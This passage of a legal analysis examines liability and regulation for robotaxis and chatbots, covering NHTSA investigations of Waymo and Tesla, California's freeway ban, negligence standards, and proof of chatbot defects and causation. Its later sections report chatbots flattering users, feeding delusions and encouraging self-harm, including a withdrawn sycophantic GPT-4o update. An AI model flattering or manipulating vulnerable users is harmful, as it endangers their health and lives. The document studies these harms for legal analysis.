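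The girl's conduct would matter too. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to the police, she crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard. A California jury would judge her by what a careful nine-year-old would do, and could reduce her damages if she fell short of that. But school zones have low speed limits because children run into the road, so her mistake would not excuse a driver who should have anticipated it.

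In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A jury would consider almost the same question. The agency does not appear to have announced a result. Its conclusion would not bind a court, but a finding that the car should have slowed down earlier would help the next injured pedestrian who sues.

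### A reasonable human or a reasonable machine

Legal scholars disagree about whether to compare a computer driver with a careful person or with other computer drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman propose that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a person, and make the manufacturer pay when the software breaches that duty. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark.

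Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), agrees that courts should judge what the computer did rather than how its maker designed it. He wants suppliers to face negligence claims instead of strict liability once their systems are safer than people, so that the law does not discourage a change that saves lives. He argues that courts should eventually compare computers with other computers, and might hold human drivers to the computer's standard.

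The human standard has practical advantages. Jurors know how people drive, so they can apply it without seeing a company's code. It is also easy to apply to the Cruise crash, since no careful person would have driven off with someone under the car. Cruise might have escaped liability under a standard based on other self-driving cars if its competitors' cars had the same blind spot.

Comparing a Waymo with a careful human driver could let the company off too lightly when a machine can do better. A careful human might have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph, so even a Waymo that reacted much more slowly would have met the standard for reaction time. Comparing it with other companies' machines would be more demanding, but Waymo has few competitors of similar size, and a new company could not fairly be expected to match the best of them when it starts out.

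Courts may not have to choose, because negligence law already expects people with unusual skill or knowledge to use it. A racing driver who could easily have avoided a crash is not excused because an ordinary driver would have hit the car too. A jury could treat a robotaxi as a driver that sees in every direction and never gets distracted, and ask what a reasonable person with those abilities would have done. In Santa Monica, the jury would then expect both the quick braking and some extra caution beside a queue that the sensors could not see through.

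### What Waymo's safety statistics can prove

Waymo's average record appears to be much better than that of human drivers. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) examined liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Data from the insurer Swiss Re suggest that human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo had 88% and 92% fewer. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the true reduction in injury claims is probably at least 70%.

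Insurance claims are a better indication of fault than crash counts. When a speeding SUV hits a Waymo at a red light, the SUV's driver has little reason to claim against Waymo. But a claim is only an allegation, and some injured people never make one.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) counted crashes instead, regardless of who caused them. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than estimated for human drivers in the cities where it operates. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Waymo, and Waymo collaborated with Swiss Re on the insurance study, so independent studies would be valuable. Still, the differences are too large to be explained by modest errors in the benchmarks.

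These figures do not cover every kind of harm. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine may cause a death without producing a crash report. An average can also hide a fault that recurs in one setting. NHTSA is examining violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered construction zones.

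A good average safety record is a strong argument for allowing robotaxis on the road, but it is little evidence of whether one of them drove carefully before a particular crash. Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and robotaxis would injure 20. If any careful driver would have avoided injuring five of those 20, those five have good negligence claims, and the 80 fewer injuries overall do not weaken them.

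In California, a driver generally cannot use a reputation for careful driving to prove that she was careful on the day of a crash. Judges have not yet decided whether that rule covers driving software, but the reasoning behind it applies equally well.

The statistics could still help Waymo against other claims. Plaintiffs will struggle to win punitive damages from a company whose cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, unless it ignored a specific danger. In a design case, Waymo could use its record to show that its system's benefits outweigh its risks. Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) goes further and argues that the performance of a whole fleet is the right measure of whether an automated car is reasonably safe.

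Under the usual risk-utility test, however, the plaintiff can propose an alternative that is the same software with one change, such as a lower speed beside a line of cars outside a school. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a human would have driven better. The slower version would keep nearly all of the safety benefit in Waymo's statistics, so the company would have to explain why it was not worth adding a few seconds to the trip, which in the Santa Monica case had no passenger.

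## Crash reports, recalls and permits

Regulators can step in before anyone is hurt, but they do not compensate victims as a damages suit does. In the United States, NHTSA oversees the safety of vehicle designs, while the states license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Neither Tesla nor Waymo needed NHTSA's approval to release its software, because carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. No federal standard sets how well driving software must drive, so NHTSA mainly relies on its power to deal with defects.

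### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. According to Mondaq, the order covers crashes in which the technology was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and which killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The 30-second window matters because the software can shut off just before impact, as Autopilot did in *Benavides*.

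An amendment that took effect in June 2025 significantly eased some of these duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days of learning about them. Companies with driverless cars must also report other crashes every month, according to NHTSA's May 2026 notice about continuing the reports. Waymo therefore reports minor scrapes that Tesla would not have to report for a customer using FSD (Supervised). Waymo also monitors its own fleet, whereas Tesla may not hear about a crash in a customer's car for some time. Both differences make it misleading to compare the two companies' raw crash counts.

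NHTSA also learns of problems from drivers' complaints, news reports and petitions. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can open a preliminary evaluation to collect incidents and ask the manufacturer for data. It then closes the evaluation or upgrades it to a more detailed engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026) describes this analysis as required before NHTSA can seek a recall. But a manufacturer can start a recall itself whenever it finds a defect.

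Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. If it refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall and ask a federal court to enforce the order. The agency rarely has to order a recall, because manufacturers usually agree to one first.

### What it means to recall software

A software recall rarely takes a car off the road. The company usually sends an update over the car's internet connection, and the owner may not need to do anything. But the company has the same legal duties as it would for a faulty brake. It must describe the defect, identify the affected vehicles and report how many it has fixed.

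Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall went through every stage of this process. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it in June 2022. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, and sent them an update with more alerts. Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

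### What the NTSB can do

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall, fine a manufacturer or withdraw a permit. In 2020 its chairman complained that Tesla had ignored the board's 2017 recommendation on geofencing, although the other five carmakers that received it had replied.

Both agencies may investigate the same crash. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA was also looking into the Texas house crash when the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software. The NTSB was trying to explain that crash, but NHTSA has to decide whether a defect puts other cars at risk, and it can't determine that just from one driver pressing the accelerator.

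### The two investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two large investigations of FSD open. The first concerns traffic violations, and the agency gives its reasons for the investigation in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The second concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis.

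| | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 7, 2025 | October 17, 2024 |
| Cars covered | 2,882,566 | 2,410,002, later widened to 3,203,754 |
| Incidents listed | 58, including 14 crashes | 9, all crashes |
| People hurt | 23 injured, none killed | 1 injured, 1 killed |
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis since March 18, 2026 |

The incident counts are from the documents that opened the first file and upgraded the second, so they are not current totals. They also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because many of the cars have FSD installed but their drivers don't use it, and drivers don't have to complain when it makes a mistake.

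Most of the traffic incidents fall into two groups. In the first, cars went through red lights, and six of these incidents ended in crashes that Tesla had to report. Some of the cars had stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. In the second, cars entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way down a road. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

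NHTSA accepts that a driver using FSD is fully responsible for the car at all times, but it is asking whether the software sometimes does something so unexpected that the driver has no time to prevent it. This could matter a great deal in court, because Tesla's usual defence is that the driver should have been supervising. If a car waits at a red light and then suddenly pulls out, even an attentive driver may not brake in time. A plaintiff could use the car's data to show how many seconds the driver had to react.

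The visibility investigation stems from Tesla's 2021 decision to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone. Tesla added software meant to detect when a camera's view was impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an improved version on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the November 2023 crash that killed Johna Story. Tesla's analysis found that the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

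Plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that a better design was feasible, while Tesla can say that its improvement might not have helped in the other six. NHTSA does not know when Tesla sent out the update or which cars have it. The agency also thinks that limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have led it to under-report crashes for part of the period. Tesla reported Story's death seven months after it happened. The delay does not by itself prove a violation, because the reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash. In August 2025, however, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into late reports from Tesla.

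Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026. The last public step in each seems to be a request for data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about the traffic violations, is dated December 3, 2025, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), about visibility, is dated July 2, 2026. The visibility investigation has been open for more than two years, and Tesla has been free to keep selling FSD during that time.

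### The dispute over Tesla's redacted reports

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was somewhere the software was designed to work. The two fatal crashes happened in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. In each, a Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance on, and another vehicle hit it and killed the driver. The published reports show that the system was on and the car was at a standstill, but not why it stopped.

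Journalists have had to match the reports to police records and local news. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) connected one report to the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member, on Route 55 in New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths. The headlines name both systems because the public reports don't make clear which one was engaged. The difference matters to a plaintiff because Tesla designed the two for different roads.

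Tesla has argued, in a case brought by *The Washington Post*, that releasing such details would help its competitors. That is plausible for the software version, which could let a rival track how each release performs. It is much less convincing for a basic account of what happened on a public road, and Waymo's published reports include one. NHTSA still receives the redacted information, and a plaintiff can normally obtain it under a court order to keep it confidential. The redactions most affect outside researchers and injured people who have not yet decided whether to sue.

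### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation the next month. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from the car.

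That explanation could not account for the violations that cameras on the Austin school district's buses kept recording. By late November the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past while the bus was still loading. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by November 17, so the recall mostly documented a completed repair.

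The repair did not end the violations. Austin's count had reached at least 24 by late January 2026, and the NTSB opened its own investigation. According to its preliminary account of a January 12 incident, the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. A software update would not necessarily prevent that mistake, which stemmed partly from staff training and the car's reliance on one person's answer.

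No child appears to have been hurt in these incidents, so courts have had no injury to compensate. A regulator is most useful in such cases, and the recall came fairly quickly, about two months after NHTSA opened its investigation. But NHTSA had no power to keep Waymo's cars away from Austin's buses while it checked whether the update worked, because it would have had to establish a defect first.

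### California's freeway order

A state that issues permits can act much faster. California does not allow driverless cars on public roads without a permit. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each stage of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. A 2026 paper from the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

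These rules do not cover Level 2. Tesla's customers can use FSD (Supervised) in California without such a permit because the law treats them as the drivers.

In the spring, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and in May the company stopped using freeways. It then recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis and began returning to freeways in July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

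The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that there had been no collision (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

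Waymo's reply is accurate but does not address the DMV's concern that the same error had come back after a recall. People work on foot in those closures, and if a car enters one at freeway speed, its first collision could kill someone.

The order took effect six days after the Burlingame incident. It was narrower than the DMV's response to Cruise in 2023, which suspended the company's driverless permits entirely. The April rules expressly allow the DMV to restrict a company's locations, speeds, fleet size or operation in bad weather, so Waymo could keep serving city streets.

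California's order applies only in that state, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To get the order lifted, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable, and there was no sign by early December that it had lifted the order.

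### Notices instead of traffic tickets

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write an ordinary traffic ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send the company a "notice of AV noncompliance" instead, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explained beforehand.

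Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine. It mainly gives the DMV a record of violations that it can use when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. For a company the size of Alphabet, a restriction or suspension is a more serious threat than a fine of a few hundred dollars, but it depends on the DMV being willing to act, and a single notice may have no consequence at all. In a Tesla using FSD (Supervised), the person in the driver's seat still gets the ticket.

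Texas instead treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under its traffic law, so Austin could cite Waymo for passing school buses.

### How regulators' decisions can affect a damages suit

A recall helps a plaintiff only if the recalled defect was related to the injury. Waymo's school-bus recall would be of little use to Jenifer Hanki, the cyclist who says she hit an opened door.

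Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a safety measure taken after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Many judges apply this rule to recalls. Under *Ault*, a plaintiff with a strict liability claim in California is more likely to be allowed to tell the jury about a later recall.

The rule does not cover a recall made before the injury. Such a recall can be powerful evidence that the company knew of the danger. Suppose a Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin tomorrow and hits a child. Waymo would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen this, and the violations after the update would help the family argue that it should have done more, perhaps by keeping its cars away from buses at school times. The family might also seek punitive damages. Waymo would answer that a company that recalls its whole fleet is not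 being reckless.

Official findings can be hard to use in court. When NHTSA opens an investigation, it has not yet made any findings, and many of the complaints it lists are unverified. Closing an investigation without a recall does not prove there was no defect. Federal rules allow a jury to hear factual findings from an authorised government investigation, unless the judge considers them untrustworthy. For NTSB accident reports, federal law bars the use of the agency's conclusions about the cause, but its investigators' factual reports can usually be admitted.

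The DMV's "imminent hazard" finding would be most useful to a road worker hit by a Waymo inside a freeway closure. A pedestrian injured on a city street would have trouble showing it was relevant.

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting federal standards does not exempt a company from liability under state tort law. A jury may consider compliance, which companies sometimes cite as proof that a car was safe, but can still find the design defective. The Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), when it rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state jury could not take that choice away. Tesla and Waymo have no similar federal rule about driving software to rely on.

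In a lawsuit, a noncompliance notice would probably matter less than the violation itself. A plaintiff who proves that a driverless car ran a red light can ask the court to presume negligence, even if no police officer saw it.

### Which of these tools exist for chatbots

No American regulator collects reports of deaths linked to chatbots the way NHTSA collects crash reports for driving software. California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but the definition focuses on disasters such as losing control of a model. A single user's suicide would probably not qualify, and a false accusation certainly would not. From July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many of those users came to harm.

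A better reporting system would be difficult to design because a chatbot company may never learn that a user died, whereas a crash happens at a definite time and the car usually records it. Reading conversations to find deaths would invade other users' privacy. A narrower rule could work more like the Standing General Order, with the deadline starting when a family, the police or a court tells the company about a death. Even heavily redacted reports would give researchers a count of reported deaths, which they now lack.

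Regulators can investigate chatbots, but mainly under consumer protection law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. State attorneys general can also investigate and sue. Chatbots have no equivalent of the NTSB, whose specialists reconstruct a single death and publish their findings even if nobody sues.

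No agency clearly has the power to order a chatbot recall. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days, much as a carmaker does in a software recall. But it acted voluntarily, with no legal duty to report a defect, and no regulator checked the replacement. The closest equivalent to a compulsory recall may be the FTC's practice of making companies delete algorithms as part of a settlement. In 2021 it required this of Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. That case was about deceiving customers over their data, so it offers little guidance on a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

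A developer does not need a permit to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the American public. A company that sells software to diagnose or treat disease may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which gives OpenAI one reason to insist that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Because a general-purpose chatbot has no permit that a state could restrict, a state that wants a dangerous feature switched off usually has to persuade a judge. Italy's data protection authority acted without going to court in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy information and an age check.

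## Proving that an AI system was defective and caused the harm

No American agency decides whether a chatbot is defective, so an injured person has to prove it in court, usually knowing far less about the system than the company that built it. The plaintiff must also show that the defect contributed to the injury.

### What an ordinary user expects of a chatbot

The consumer-expectations test is hard to apply to a product that is usually right. Someone who has had a hundred good answers has reason to trust the next one, so a more accurate chatbot creates higher expectations. But most users have also seen chatbots make mistakes, so a jury could hardly find that they expect every answer to be correct.

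The answer probably depends on the kind of mistake. People may tolerate a wrong date for a battle, but they don't expect a medicine dose ten times too high. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer expectations test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. A chatbot that urges a child to die is a similar failure. A subtle error about how two drugs interact is more like the failure in *Soule* itself, where a wheel assembly collapsed in a collision and jurors needed experts to assess it.

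The test also works badly when the victim was not the user. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a case about the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer of the fertilizer used in the bomb because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, a court would consider what Stein-Erik Soelberg expected of ChatGPT rather than what the mother he killed was entitled to expect.

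Few cases will depend on consumer expectations alone. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts now use risk-utility analysis to decide what consumers can fairly expect. Under that analysis, consumers can expect the safety features that are worth their cost, so the parties argue over which features those are.

### Alternative designs when nobody wrote the faulty rule

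The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could name three features that Tesla had left out. A chatbot plaintiff usually can't point to a bad line of code, because an automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that determine the chatbot's output. Ramakrishnan describes these numbers as "discovered rather than designed".

The plaintiff can prove a defect without finding the fault inside the model. Under the usual risk-utility test, it is enough to show that a safer, affordable and practical alternative design existed, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. California's test is even easier for plaintiffs. Its standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reprints, requires the plaintiff to prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Law360's *How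 Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for the defence side, lists feasible alternative design among the principles that still limit these claims, but that limit is weaker in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are.

One alternative is a filter, a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the availability of a feasible filter is itself evidence of a defect, and that safeguards users can easily get around are an unreasonable design choice. This argument is easier for the Raines to make because they would only be asking OpenAI to act on scores that its moderation software already produced.

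A developer could also train the model to refuse certain questions, which is simple but blocks good answers along with bad ones. Or it could use retrieval, where the software looks up a trusted source, such as an official drug label, and bases its answer on that. Retrieval makes errors easier to spot but does not prevent all of them, as the Munich case involving Google's AI Overviews showed.

Another version of the model may be the easiest alternative design to find. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it showed that going back to an earlier version can be practical. A later version is less useful to a plaintiff because the alternative must have been feasible when the company made the product. For a power tool, the relevant date is the day it left the factory, but a developer supplies its chatbot afresh every day, so a plaintiff can argue for the day of the conversation.

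Replacing the whole model, though, also changes millions of other answers. Under the comments to the 1998 Restatement, an alternative design does not count if it would have introduced other dangers as great as the one it removed. A plaintiff who proposes an older model may therefore have to defend everything that model got wrong, which is much more than they would have to defend if they proposed a filter for drug doses.

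An alternative design could change how a chatbot responds without changing its knowledge. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton expect plaintiffs to argue that a system could have slowed, escalated or qualified its advice (*Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). OpenAI has since built a form of escalation called Trusted Contact. Introduced in May 2026, it lets an adult nominate someone for the company to notify if its software and reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026). The feature shows that escalation is possible, but it helps only people who nominate somebody before a crisis.

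### An invented example of the cost of a safety check

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about medicine doses and makes two errors per million, each injuring one person, for a total of 20 injuries a year. A check would cut the rate to 0.5 per million, leaving five injuries and avoiding 15. If each injury costs $200,000, the check prevents $3 million of harm a year.

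In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The check prevents an average of 30 cents of harm per question. Leaving it out looks unreasonable if it costs $1 million a year, or 10 cents per question, but the developer has a good defence if it costs $5 million, or 50 cents per question.

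This leaves out the good answers that the check blocks by mistake. Suppose each one would have been worth $5 to the user.

| Annual cost of the check | Good answers lost | Value of those answers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | none | none | $2 million |
| $1 million | 200,000 (2%) | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million | 500,000 (5%) | $2.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| $5 million | none | none | −$2 million |

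The cheap check stops being worthwhile once it blocks more than 400,000 good answers, or 4% of the total. Refusals can also cause injuries. If ten people guess the dose after the chatbot refuses to answer and hurt themselves, the check prevents a net five injuries. Preventing those is worth $1 million, which just covers the cost of running the check.

The result depends just as much on the value assigned to an injury. If one of the 15 injuries were a death that a jury valued at $10 million, the check would prevent $12.8 million of harm, and even the $5 million version would cost less than the harm it prevented. Lawyers on both sides will therefore argue more about the inputs than the arithmetic.

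*Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities of harm, which are usually guesswork in negligence cases. But developers have mixed incentives to measure these probabilities. Ramakrishnan points out that testing helps a company show that it took care, but the results can also show that it knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

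### The probability that a defect caused an injury

In the invented example, 20 people are injured without the check, and five would have been injured with it. If nothing else is known about one of the 20, there is a 75% chance (15 in 20) that the check would have prevented her injury. That meets the civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not.

The general formula uses relative risk (RR), which is how many times more common an injury is among people exposed to something than among similar people who were not. The probability that the exposure caused a given injury is

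(RR − 1) / RR

The risk without the check is four times the risk with it, so the formula gives 3/4, the same 75%. A relative risk of exactly 2 gives 50%, which is not enough, so the plaintiff needs a relative risk above 2.

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 75% |

The cut-off produces odd results. If the check had reduced the error rate only from 2 per million to 1.2, it would have prevented eight of the 20 injuries. But each victim would have only a 40% chance of being one of the eight, so on these statistics alone all 20 would lose their cases.

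Courts have used the formula mainly in cases about drugs and toxic substances. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), in which a federal court in California applied it to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. According to the blog, the Fifth Circuit held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk. Other courts have resisted such a strict rule. The Ninth Circuit, for example, reversed a trial judge who had required a doubling in a case about radiation from the Hanford nuclear site.

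The formula is reliable only if the exposed and unexposed groups are alike in other ways and the plaintiff resembles the people in the study. It also assumes that the exposure caused only the extra cases. Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola’s Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* disputes a passage that cites the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins for the point that an exposure can cause more cases than the excess. For example, it might bring on an illness earlier than the person would otherwise have developed it. The blog replies that plaintiffs usually have no evidence for this more complicated account.

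The formula has another weakness when applied to chatbots, which may help some people and harm others. If a chatbot prevented ten suicides and caused ten others, users would die by suicide at the same rate as non-users. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero, even though the chatbot had caused ten deaths.

### What the evidence on chatbots shows

Population studies matter most for suicide and psychosis, because both also affect people who have never used a chatbot. They are not needed to connect a wrong dose to an overdose an hour later. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which federal judges consult, describes epidemiology as the study of whether exposure is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs in a population. The published evidence on chatbots is largely surveys and case reports, which do not compare rates of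 suicide or psychosis between users and non-users.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) summarises a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey measures what teenagers remember chatbots saying, and does not show whether chatbot users were more likely to harm themselves than similar teenagers who never used one. The review also cites a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. If unhappy people use chatbots more, chatbot users could have a higher suicide rate even without chatbots causing any harm.

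Case reports show what can happen but not how often. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) includes a review of 36 cases from the media, which tend to report the worst outcomes. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that a chatbot's flattery and false answers combine with a user's existing vulnerabilities to produce delusions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks. If that is right, an expert should examine the whole conversation instead of looking for a single message that caused the harm.

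A plaintiff does not have to prove that a chatbot was the only cause of the harm. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, treats AI as one part of a patient's environment and not as an independent cause of harmful behaviour. This is sensible clinical advice that OpenAI's lawyers may cite, but it doesn't decide a lawsuit.

Developers may hold much better data. Companies often release a new model to some users before others, so they could compare self-harm messages from users of the old and new versions over the same period. This would also be more relevant to a design case than comparing users with non-users, because the plaintiff has to show that the defect caused the harm, and a safer chatbot might have left the same person just as ill.

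Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Doctors had little experience of such overdoses, so there were no good statistics. The federal appeals court for New York and Connecticut reasoned that an overdose is negligent because it makes injuries more likely, so if an injury of that kind occurs, the judge can find that the overdose caused it. A plaintiff whose chatbot gave the wrong dose could use this argument almost unchanged. It would be harder to use in *Raine*, where OpenAI can point to suicidal thoughts that began before the use of ChatGPT.

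### Conversation logs and vehicle data

A modern car records its speed, steering, pedal use and often video, so engineers can reconstruct a crash second by second, but those records do not show why the software made a decision. A chatbot log contains the exact words that allegedly caused the harm, and jurors can read it without an engineer's help. Judge Conway's opinion in *Garcia*, which Rinkerman quotes, reproduces the messages Sewell Setzer exchanged with the chatbot moments before he shot himself.

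A chat log can also mislead because it does not record whether the user believed an answer, what else he read or whom he spoke to. The user's own copy leaves out the developer's hidden instructions to the model, the model's version and any scores from safety filters. A plaintiff has to get those from the company, and should ask it to preserve them before it deletes them in the ordinary course of business.

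If a company publishes a model for people to run on their own computers, it may have no log of what they do with it. Ramakrishnan notes that victims will then struggle to prove which model a wrongdoer used. This gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the kind of release they control least, although a careless choice of release could itself make them liable for negligence.

### Answers that nobody can reproduce

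Repeated tests of a suspect brake should give much the same result, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If OpenAI's expert repeats a question from a chat log and gets good advice, that does not disprove the log's record of a dangerous answer.

Repeated tests can still measure how often an error occurs, but rare errors require a great many tests. At the hypothetical rate of two errors per million, an expert would have to ask roughly 1.5 million dosage questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. Repeating the plaintiff's exact conversation is far more efficient, because something in it may have made the error much more likely.

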